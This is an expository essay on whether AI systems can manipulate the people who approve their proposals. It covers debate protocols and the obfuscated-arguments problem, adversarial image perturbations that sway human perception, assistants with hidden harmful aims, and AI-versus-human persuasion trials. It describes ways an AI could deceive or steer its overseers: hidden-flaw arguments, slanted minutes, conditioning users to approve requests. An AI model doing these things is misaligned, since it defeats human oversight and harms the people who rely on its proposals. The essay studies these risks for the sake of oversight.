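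Models of persuasion seldom account for the effort of finding a good message. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats the computation this takes, whether by people or machines, as a key part of that effort. On this view, cheap computing power should make persuasion more common, even if people become no easier to persuade.

### Fifty steps that all look right

An AI that argues for weeks can ask for agreement one step at a time. Suppose its conclusion depends on 50 steps, each with an independent 98 per cent chance of being sound. The chance that every step is sound is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. A judge who rates each step as very probably sound is right every time, but she should still bet against the argument as a whole. For the whole argument to have a 90 per cent chance of holding, each step would have to be about 99.8 per cent reliable, and it's doubtful that anyone can tell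 98 from 99.8 per cent by reading carefully.

The 36 per cent figure assumes that the steps fail independently. If they all depend on one doubtful assumption and fail together, the chance that the argument holds is 98 per cent. If exactly one step is wrong every time, and it's equally likely to be any of them, each step is still 98 per cent reliable but the argument never holds. The 36 per cent is also the chance that the argument holds, not that the conclusion is true, since there may be other good reasons for the conclusion. Finally, the calculation assumes that errors are accidental. If selection has favoured AIs that win approval, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that judges overlook, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

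Length alone does not make an argument unreliable. If an argument has 50 separate pieces of evidence, each 98 per cent reliable, and the conclusion needs only a majority of them, the conclusion is almost certain to hold.

### Refusing to be convinced

One defence is to stop following such arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander (2013) argued for this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox ancient history and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and the rebuttals to the rebuttals, which persuaded him again. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose theories all seemed practically proven but contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in this field and decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

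Alexander's justification is Bayesian. Suppose a councillor gives a claim a 10 per cent chance of being true and then hears an argument for it that she can't fault. If 90 per cent of true claims have such an argument and only 10 per cent of false ones do, she should raise her estimate to 50 per cent. If a clever persuader can supply one for 90 per cent of false claims too, she has learned nothing and should stay at 10 per cent. How far she should update depends on how often she would have heard an equally good argument if the claim were false, and with a sufficiently capable AI that may be nearly always.

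A law student who commented on the essay had been researching the history of eugenics and found the old arguments for compulsory sterilisation very convincing. When the US Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell*, only Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. The student couldn't say why Butler alone got it right, or whether he was lucky.

The drawback is that people who refuse arguments can't discover that something basic is wrong. Alexander accepts this, and he is glad that some people never learn the habit, even though he thinks they are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky. He reserves the habit mostly for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

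Ignoring arguments one can't evaluate does more harm in an approval scheme. People want an AI's proposals partly because it may know things that they don't, and a committee that ignores every argument it can't evaluate will also ignore a correct warning about the tunnel. Alexander could defer to the archaeologists, but there may be no expert consensus about a new plan for one particular city. Refusing the plan then leaves the city with whatever happens if the committee does nothing, which isn't always safe.

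### Two AIs argue in front of a judge

The judge could have a second AI to refute the persuader. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems in this way. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human then decides which of them said the most true and useful things. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

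In one of their examples, two AIs debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of the passport. She also doesn't need to weigh everything that could be said about Alaska and Bali, because good debaters go straight to the point that decides the answer. This depends on it being harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie, a claim that Irving and colleagues regard as open to testing.

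"AI Safety via Debate" supports its proposal with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they need. The paper replaces the human with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, such a program can answer the questions in the class P. If it is given a proposed answer to check, it can answer those in NP, which includes puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to verify. If it judges a debate between perfect players, and the number of moves may also grow polynomially, it can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

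The reason is that a debate has the same form as these problems. Write H for the judge program, q for the question and x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on for the moves. Alice can win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

that is, if she has a first move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a next move, and so on until the judge rules for her. Every problem in PSPACE can take this form.

Counting prime numbers shows how little the judge has to do. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to her total. Because the total is false, at least one of the figures must be false too. Bob picks a false one, and Alice splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, and the judge tests that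 number without seeing the rest of the count.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. Both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Whoever sets up the debate can choose a judge program to suit the problem, and its verdict counts as the truth by definition, so the debaters cannot mislead it. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave the question of how well people judge to experiments. In their own first test, the judge was an image classifier given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

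### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate experiments with people in all the roles cast doubt on the claim that lies are easy to refute. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

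Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a huge number known to be the product of smaller ones, though nobody has found them. The honest debater says that it has prime factors and cites a test that proves it. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has none at all. One of these two claims must be false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number. In the prime-counting debate, Bob could identify the false half only because the theorem gives him unlimited computing power.

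The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest side's proof contains a mistake somewhere. The judge then sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists that there is a flaw but can't point to it. Every step in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one. If one of the dishonest argument's 50 steps is wrong, checking five at random will find it 10 per cent of the time.

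Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 would fool anyone for long, since a judge could learn that searching for factors is much harder than running the test. They were more worried by their physics questions, where they could construct such arguments in every case they had studied. To do this, a debater picks a substantial subclaim that is probably true if the desired answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if that answer is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats. If the answer is wrong, the debater soon has a stock of plausible false claims to build on. Rejecting every long and complicated argument would not solve the problem, because honest arguments can look the same. One honest argument about icebergs had more than 20 parts before any branch reached a claim simple enough to judge.

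They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument is short or because it would fail only if it had many flaws. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified this way. An expert may have good reason to be 90 per cent confident but be unable to write out a case that a layperson could check step by step, because part of that confidence comes from experience.

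### A debater who only has to estimate

One way around the problem is to require the debaters to write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols of this kind, in which an honest debater with limited computing power can beat a dishonest one with far more. But this requirement removes the advantage of examining only the disputed part.

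*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task instead. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is, and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In each round, she earns a reward if Bob's new estimates differ from his earlier one in the direction she predicted. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

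Suppose an argument has 50 steps and one hidden flaw. Bob can say that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each step a 98 per cent chance of being true and the conclusion no chance. To earn much, Alice would have to find a step where 98 per cent is badly wrong. The only such step is the flawed one, which she can't find either, so hiding the flaw from Bob no longer helps her.

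This also makes it harder for an honest Alice to win. If her 50 steps are all correct, a dishonest Bob can give the same estimates, be off by only 2 percentage points on each step, and still be completely wrong about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee her success only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε. A chain of 50 steps that must all hold has ρ = 50. If a drug works in two thirds of all studies and the claim needs only a majority, ρ is 4.

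She must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly herself. If she has only an unstable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim, which is a safer mistake than accepting a false one. For chains of strict logic, such as mathematical proofs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check the proof and debate could handle the rest.

The guarantee against a dishonest Alice doesn't need stability, but it holds only on average over many questions, so she may still win on some of them. Bob also needs more computing power than she does, and the amount he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so the debaters would have to spread 50 steps over several rounds. An earlier version defined stability in a way that made the proof of the main theorem fail. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.

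The same three helped write *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), which presents a simpler protocol. Alice again breaks her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob may object that the conclusion depends too heavily on single parts, and if he is right, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate moves on to that part.

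Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim that needs a majority. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of exposing her by checking one at random. If she said 50 of 99, which the protocol doesn't allow, a single bad paper would be enough to overturn the majority, and Bob would have a 1 in 50 chance of picking it.

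Honesty is now each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. The number of runs needed to catch a false claim depends on ρ and on the number of levels, d. One run catches it with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, and about 190 runs are enough for a 95 per cent chance of catching it. With ρ = 50 it would be 1 in 125,000, which is no better than picking one of the 50 × 50 × 50 final claims at random. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers, so changing the rules of such a protocol won't make long, fragile arguments easy to check.

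All of these guarantees assume that the human answers the final, simple questions correctly. Small errors there add up. If the judge gets 1 per cent of the final questions wrong and one lost run is enough to reject the claim, an honest Alice survives 190 runs only 15 per cent of the time. A more forgiving rule could allow for random mistakes but would need more runs. It would not help if a debater could push the judge's mistakes in one direction, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems they have not solved.

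## Laboratory experiments on what people see and choose

Experiments with pictures are the simplest way to test whether someone can push people's mistakes in one direction. Researchers know what each picture shows, control everything the viewer sees, and can compare people's answers to two nearly identical pictures.

### How to compute an adversarial perturbation

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. A 256-by-256-pixel colour picture consists of 196,608 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each from 0 to 255. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph "dog", and an attacker wants it to return "cat" instead.

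The attacker first calculates, for every number, whether raising it slightly would make "cat" more or less probable. The attacker then moves each number a little in the helpful direction, recalculates and repeats. To keep the picture close to the original, no number may end up more than ε levels from where it started. If x is the original picture and δ the change, the attacker looks for the δ that

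maximises P(cat | x + δ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every number i.

Many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. Suppose, to simplify, that changing any one of the picture's 196,608 numbers by one level moves the classifier's score for "cat" up or down by 0.0001. If the attacker changes every number by two levels, always in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 196,608 × 2 × 0.0001, or about 39. If the attacker still changes every number by two levels but picks the directions at random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by only about 0.09.

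Experimenters can therefore test whether a perturbation does more than degrade the photograph. They flip the perturbation upside down or mirror it before adding it, which keeps the amount of distortion the same but moves the changes away from where they were designed to fall.

Nobody can do this calculation for a human brain, so an attacker has to compute the perturbation on classifiers and hope it also works on people. Perturbations computed this way often work on other classifiers the attacker has never seen.

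### Faint changes, with little time and with plenty

In 2018, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether pictures altered to fool neural networks also fool people. They computed each alteration on ten networks at once, and blurred the pictures for these networks roughly as the human eye does away from the centre of gaze. They showed the altered pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

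People made more mistakes on these pictures than on pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog". They chose the intended label more often than chance. A perturbation that merely spoiled the picture could cause mistakes, but it would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

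In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the upside-down control. Their brief-viewing experiment also had 38 people and used perturbations of the same size, up to 32 levels, so it may be a new analysis of the same data rather than independent confirmation. A change of 32 levels is large enough to notice. It might also hide the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, which would cause errors without any deeper influence. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the effect. When about 50 other people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they got 13.5 per cent of the altered pictures wrong, against 8.9 per cent of the controls.

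They therefore ran three experiments with much smaller changes, of at most 2 to 16 levels. Each person saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, without a time limit, and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Someone guessing would have a 50% chance of picking the version that the networks favoured.

- The first experiment, with 389 people, used photographs that really showed the animal or object in question. One version looked more like a cat to the networks, and the other less. People favoured the first by 3 to 5 percentage points over chance. This could be a simple matter of sharpness, since a sharper cat may look more like a cat.
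- The second, with 396 people, used photographs of something else. It compared a version altered towards "cat" with one that carried the same perturbation mirrored left to right. People favoured the altered version by 5 to 7 points.
- In the third, with 389 people, the researchers altered a photograph towards two different wrong labels. For example, one version of an omelette might lean towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The bias was again 5 to 7 points, and people's choices changed with the question, so they weren't just picking the more distorted picture.

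So altered pictures can push people's choices in a particular direction, even when people have time to look, but the effect is weak. With changes of at most two levels, people in the third experiment gave the intended answer 52 per cent of the time, while a network that the researchers had not used to compute the changes gave it 85 per cent of the time. It was also hard to predict which pictures would work on people. Pictures that swayed another network more also tended to sway people more, but the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.29.

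The set-up also made the effect of the push as easy to detect as possible, because both versions showed the same omelette and viewers had almost nothing else to go on. When people saw a single altered picture and had to say what it showed, they made few errors, even with changes of up to 16 levels. For the transport committee, a comparable task would be choosing which of two nearly identical pictures of a tram stop looks more inviting. That is very different from voting on the tunnel when a councillor has a reason to oppose it.

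Suppose, though, that all seven councillors were undecided, and a picture raised each one's chance of voting yes from 50 to 52 per cent. If they voted independently, the chance of a majority would rise from 50 to about 54 per cent. That is a small gain for a proposer who needs one particular committee to agree. The same 2-point increase would matter far more to someone who shows pictures to a million undecided people, since it would change about 20,000 of their choices.

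In either case, a proposer would gain little from making an image look more like a cat. Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether a perturbation could make a face seem more trustworthy, which would be closer to what a proposer wants.

### Larger changes from networks that resist attack

Effects can be much larger when the perturbation comes from a network that has had adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly alter pictures to fool the network and train it to give the right label anyway. The network learns to ignore faint noise, and the changes that still fool it tend to affect people too. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to alter pictures of animals. They showed each picture for 200 milliseconds to people recruited online, 119 in all, and asked them to choose one of nine categories, such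 as dog, bird or crab.

When the aim was to get any wrong answer, people reported a different category about 90 per cent of the time. When the aim was a particular wrong answer, people gave that answer 60 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent by chance. Both figures include a correction for careless answers. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people reported a different category. The method also worked on ordinary photographs from the internet and social media, where people gave the intended answer 55 per cent of the time. Changes of the same size made using standard networks had almost no effect. Blending in a real photograph of the intended animal, up to the same limit, didn't work either.

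The failure of the standard networks is consistent with the findings of Veerabadran and colleagues, who used mostly standard networks but had viewers compare two versions of one picture. Such a comparison can reveal a very slight leaning, whereas a person who has to name an animal from a list of nine will still say "dog" if the picture looks 2 per cent more like a cat.

How large were these changes? Gaziv and colleagues limited the total change, not the change to each number. They used a scale from 0 to 1 and 150,528 numbers per picture, and their limit of 30 applied to the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The average change per number, in the root-mean-square sense, was therefore at most

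30/√150,528 ≈ 0.077,

or about 20 levels out of 255. Some numbers could change much more. If all the change fell on a tenth of them, each of those would move by about 62 levels.

The paper reports no test of whether viewers could tell that a picture had been altered. They probably could have if they had looked for changes or seen the original alongside. Elsayed and colleagues said their own changes, of up to 32 levels, were large enough for people to notice on a screen. But the people in this experiment saw each picture for a fifth of a second and only had to name an animal.

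It is also unclear whether these people were wrong. If the alteration gives a dog a beak and feathers, "bird" may be a fair description of the new picture. Elsayed and colleagues considered this question for their own pictures and argued that the true category had not changed, because people with unlimited time still recognised it. Gaziv and colleagues never gave viewers more than 800 milliseconds. Their results show that software can make small changes to a picture so that people see something else, but not that people will see a bird where careful inspection would find only a dog. The equivalent in a transport plan is an artist's impression with a wide pavement that the plan doesn't include, which a councillor can check against the technical drawings.

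Gaziv and colleagues call their estimated effect sizes lower bounds, because their networks are imperfect models of human vision and better ones might find stronger perturbations. Veerabadran and colleagues found some support for this when they asked 396 people which of two types of network produced pictures that looked more like the intended object. People preferred pictures from the type that relied more on shape, as human vision does.

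### A dispute about how far people and machines agree

An earlier dispute shows how much the choice of measure matters. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people patterns that look meaningless but that a classifier confidently labels as objects. For each pattern, people guessed which of two labels the machine had chosen. They were right 74 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. In a harder version, people picked from 48 labels to say what each of 48 patterns was. Zhou and Firestone reported that 90 per cent of people matched the machine's labels more often than chance.

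Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that people had given the machine's label for only about 10 per cent of the patterns in that version, compared with 2 per cent expected by chance. Both descriptions are correct. With 48 patterns and 48 labels, a guesser gets one match on average, so anyone with two matches was above chance. Half of the people with exactly one match also counted as agreeing. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45 per cent of blindfolded people would agree with the machine by this measure. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on at least half the patterns.

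The researchers then changed the labels. One pattern was a glowing orange curve that the machine classified as a volcano. Some people chose between "volcano" and three random labels, others between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which might have such a curve. Chance was 25 per cent in both cases. Across ten patterns, people agreed with the machine 50 per cent of the time with random labels but 28.5 per cent with competing ones, apparently because they had been guessing from colour and shape.

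Part of this criticism does not apply to the perturbation experiments. Two versions of the same omelette have nearly the same colours and shapes, so viewers guessing from colour and shape would not favour either. But they had to pick one, and we don't know how many would have said "neither" if they could. Similarly, a faint preference can decide the vote of a committee that must choose between plan A and plan B. If the committee can reject both or ask for a third, the same preference may have no effect.

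### Brain responses, measured and predicted

Some researchers design pictures to drive particular parts of the brain, without relying on people's answers. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tested such pictures on three macaque monkeys with electrodes implanted in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that recognises objects. On the first day they showed a monkey more than 10,000 photographs and recorded the responses at about ten sites. Overnight they fitted a neural network to these responses and used it to alter new photographs so that one site would respond more and the others would stay the same. The next day they showed the monkey the altered photographs.

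The altered photographs largely had the intended effect. In one example, a site that produced 54 to 294 electrical spikes per second for ordinary photographs averaged 514 for the altered ones, while the other sites changed little. When the goal was a pattern across ten sites, the intended change was about two and a half times as large as the unintended one. The network had predicted stronger effects with less unintended change.

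The researchers could barely see the changes to the photographs, and they did not test whether the monkeys saw or behaved any differently. One explanation they offer is that many patterns of activity in this part of the brain may correspond to the same perception. If so, a picture could greatly change the response of individual cells without changing the animal's judgement. They also speculate that such pictures might affect brain areas involved in decisions and emotions, but nobody has measured that.

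The method also needs a new perturbation for every photograph. In the researchers' simulations, a single perturbation for use on any picture had no net effect. An AI that supplies the pictures could meet this requirement, since it knows exactly what the judge will look at. But it would have no electrodes in the judge's brain, so it would have to rely on a general model of human brains.

Models can predict brain responses, but their predictions are much weaker evidence than recordings. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, used TRIBE v2, a model that predicts brain-scan responses to video, to search for still pictures that would most excite seven brain areas. For an area that responds to faces, the search produced distorted faces, with a predicted response about four times that for a photograph of a real face. Nobody viewed these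 pictures in a scanner, so the fourfold increase is only the model's prediction. Bladon and Bent describe the pictures as adversarial.

There is good reason to be cautious about such predictions. *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) tested a range of models that all predicted human brain scans about equally well. Changes too faint for people to notice could swing a model's prediction from one extreme to the other, but a change that worked on one model often failed on another. If such a change controlled the brain, models that predict the brain equally well should respond to it similarly. Predictions from models with adversarial training were more stable, and perturbations made for those models worked better on other models, which fits with the results in people. This study didn't measure any brain's response to the altered pictures either.

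### Flashes that cause seizures

Armstrong mentions coloured flashes as one way a proposal might affect the people inspecting it. Flashes can strongly affect the body. In December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* on Japanese television showed red and blue flashes, alternating about 12 times a second, for several seconds. Ambulances took 685 viewers, most of them children, to hospital, many with seizures. In some people, rapid flicker triggers the abnormal, synchronised brain activity of an epileptic seizure, and many of them don't know they are susceptible until it happens.

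This is the clearest case of a visual pattern overpowering people, and it needed no knowledge of the individual viewers. But it affected only a small fraction of the audience, and everyone noticed. Most importantly, a seizure prevents people from judging but doesn't make them more likely to approve. A proposer could use flashes to disable a vulnerable inspector, but if the rules require that inspector's approval, the proposal would not pass.

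### Steering choices without an argument

People also learn from the results of their choices, so someone who controls those results can steer what they choose next. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a program to do this in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. In their first task, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and saw either a happy face, which was the reward, or a sad one. Before each choice, the program decided which squares would earn a happy face. It tried to get people to choose one square, the target, as often as possible, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task.

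Training the program took far too many attempts to use people directly, so the researchers first trained a neural network to imitate the choices of 484 people who had done the task without an adversary. The program then practised on this imitation. When 157 new people played against the program, they chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the imitation, although both squares had the same number of rewards.

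The program worked mainly through timing. It tended to put rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one. If it places all 25 target rewards on turns when the person has an 80 per cent chance of choosing the target, and all 25 others on turns when the person has a 20 per cent chance of choosing the other square, the person will collect about 20 rewards from the target and only 5 from the other, even though both squares were given the same number.

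In the second task, people had to respond to one signal and hold back at another, and the program ordered the signals to cause mistakes. The third was a trust game with money, in which one version of the program tried to earn as much as possible and another tried to produce a fair split. Dezfouli and colleagues report that the programs steered people in all three tasks. In a news release, CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency behind the study, quoted Dezfouli as calling the work theoretical but its implications potentially "quite staggering".

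Some people are harder to steer than others. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted small, interpretable networks to people's choices in the first two kinds of task and classed 36 per cent of people as resistant. People's choices before the manipulation predicted how susceptible they would be, with an absolute correlation of 0.60. The researchers propose using such measurements to detect manipulation, by checking whether users' choices have drifted outside the normal range. A proposer could use the same measurements to find the most susceptible judges.

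These tasks are much more like approving an AI agent's actions all day than voting on a transport plan, where councillors have documents to read and won't learn the results for years. If every refusal of the agent's requests leads to delays and repeated requests, and every approval to quick progress, the user may learn to approve. This would require no false statements or persuasive arguments, but none of the experiments here tested it.

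### Defending a choice one did not make

Work on choice blindness suggests that people often don't notice when something has interfered with their decisions, even when they have to explain them. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but on some trials he used a conjuring trick to hand them the other one.

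People noticed about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and at most 26 per cent counting suspicions they voiced only later. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, and some mentioned features that only that face had.

The effect extends to political views. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall and colleagues asked Swedish voters before a general election about issues that divided the left and right blocs. They secretly changed some of the answers so that each person's overall score fell in the opposite bloc, then asked people to explain the answers. People detected no more than 22 per cent of the changes, and 92 per cent of people accepted the false overall score as their own. Afterwards, up to 48 per cent seemed willing to consider switching blocs.

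An AI that keeps a committee's minutes could do something similar without sleight of hand. It might record that the councillors had put journey times first, when they had only said that journey times mattered. Some councillors might then defend this priority as their own and judge the plan by it. The experiments show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that a judgement was the speaker's own. They don't show how often people would accept a false account of their views after discussing an issue for weeks and keeping their own notes.

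### Assistants with a hidden aim

The experiment in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an approval scheme, because people assessed several options with an AI adviser. The researchers randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants and gave them decisions about money, such as purchases, or about emotional matters, such as a conflict with someone. The first assistant tried to help. The second secretly aimed to move people towards an option that was worse for them. The third had the same hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

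| Assistant | Shift to a harmful option: money | Shift to a harmful option: emotional matters |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The hidden aim added 24 to 30 percentage points, much more than the perturbations in the side-by-side experiments. The list of tactics added nothing, so a designer doesn't need to know psychology to build a manipulative assistant. But the 62 per cent figure for financial decisions overstates the hidden aim's influence, since more than a third of people moved towards a harmful option even with the helpful assistant. The experiment also can't separate hidden pressure from ordinary persuasion, because the assistants talked with people and could give them reasons. People decided in a single session, without colleagues or outside checks.

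### What a test of approval would need

None of these experiments got anyone to approve a complex plan. The best-controlled ones measured the smallest decisions, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat. None of the picture experiments measured whether the influence lasted after the picture was gone. Nor did any of them test specialists judging work in their own field, with time to investigate and something to lose from a mistake.

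A direct test could use the transport plan with the tunnel through bad ground. Researchers would recruit city officials who review such plans for a living, give them several days and the right to ask questions, and pay them for correct decisions. All would get the same facts, with the ground survey in an appendix. For one group, software would test thousands of versions on other reviewers and choose the pictures, layout and page order that won the most approvals. A second group would get a version that had not been selected for winning approvals. A third would get the second group's version with a plain statement on the first page that the ground will double the tunnel's cost.

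Suppose 20 per cent of the officials approve the plan when they know about the ground, 30 per cent approve the ordinary version, and 50 per cent approve the selected one. The 10-point difference between the first two groups would measure false approvals that happen because people overlook the problem, and the further 20 points would measure what the selected presentation adds. Without the informed group, nobody could tell how many of the approvals were false.

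The officials should also review a sound plan in both kinds of presentation. If the selected presentation raises approval of good and bad plans equally, it makes people more generous in general, but if it mostly helps the bad plan, it is hiding the fault. The researchers would need to ask whether anyone noticed anything odd, and repeat the vote some weeks later to see whether the effect lasts.

The experiment would need about 90 officials in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 50 per cent. For a rise from 30 to 35 per cent, which is closer to the effects of faint perturbations, it would need about 1,400 in each group. Veerabadran and colleagues could detect shifts of this size with fewer than 400 people per experiment because each person made many quick choices, whereas an official can study only a few plans.

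## Randomised trials of persuasion in conversation

Trials of persuasion in conversation have had far more participants than the experiments with pictures or hidden aims, and some compare AI systems with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems and human persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

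### AI systems against debaters and canvassers

In the first three experiments, participants recruited online exchanged typed messages with a partner who argued for one of ten positions on British policy. The partner was either a person or an AI, such as a version of Claude, GPT, Grok or Gemini, and nobody told the participants which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after the conversation on three scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

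The control group also chatted with an AI, but about a neutral, non-political topic. Comparing against this "active control" also removes any effect of simply chatting with an AI.

Across the first two experiments, the AI moved attitudes by an average of 13.9 percentage points relative to the control group, more than any group of human persuaders did.

| Human persuaders | Background and preparation | AI's lead |
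|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Recruited from the same online platform as the participants | 8.2 points |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 earlier conversations each; saw the issues a week ahead | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | World championship debaters; about five practice conversations each | 4.6 points |
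| Coached elite debaters | Practised against the AI and saw what it would have said | 4.1 points |

The 4.6-point figure for the elite debaters compares them with the AI's results across several experiments. Within their own experiment, they trailed the AI by 6.0 points. The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since they competed for £1,000 bonuses and the researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour.

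Among people who opposed the position at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. Some of them would have changed sides without hearing any argument, because people near the middle of a scale often give a slightly different answer the second time. But that happens whoever the partner is, so it can't explain why the share who changed sides was 16.5 percentage points higher with the AI than with human persuaders.

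In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. People gave 6.6 pence more than the control group after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI. So the AI can influence what people do as well as how they answer a questionnaire, although a pound that someone has just received is easy to give away.

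All of these conversations took place in writing, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied. They might do better in person, and with people who already know and trust them, such as colleagues on the transport committee.

### Speed, length and the number of claims

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the elite debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Over six messages, the AI wrote about 1,760 words and the debater about 320.

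To test whether this explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI systems write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. These limits reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, which put it level with the coached debaters.

The restriction also cut the number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjustment for the number of claims, the AI's lead over people was no longer distinguishable from zero.

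This is good evidence that volume matters, but it doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuade people. The restriction changed speed, length and the number of claims at once, and the comparison across 13 groups shows only a correlation. It is also unclear why more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its contents. This last possibility would be the most worrying for the transport committee, because the AI could then gain support for the tunnel by adding irrelevant claims.

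Rapport and storytelling did not make up the difference. In 71 per cent of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

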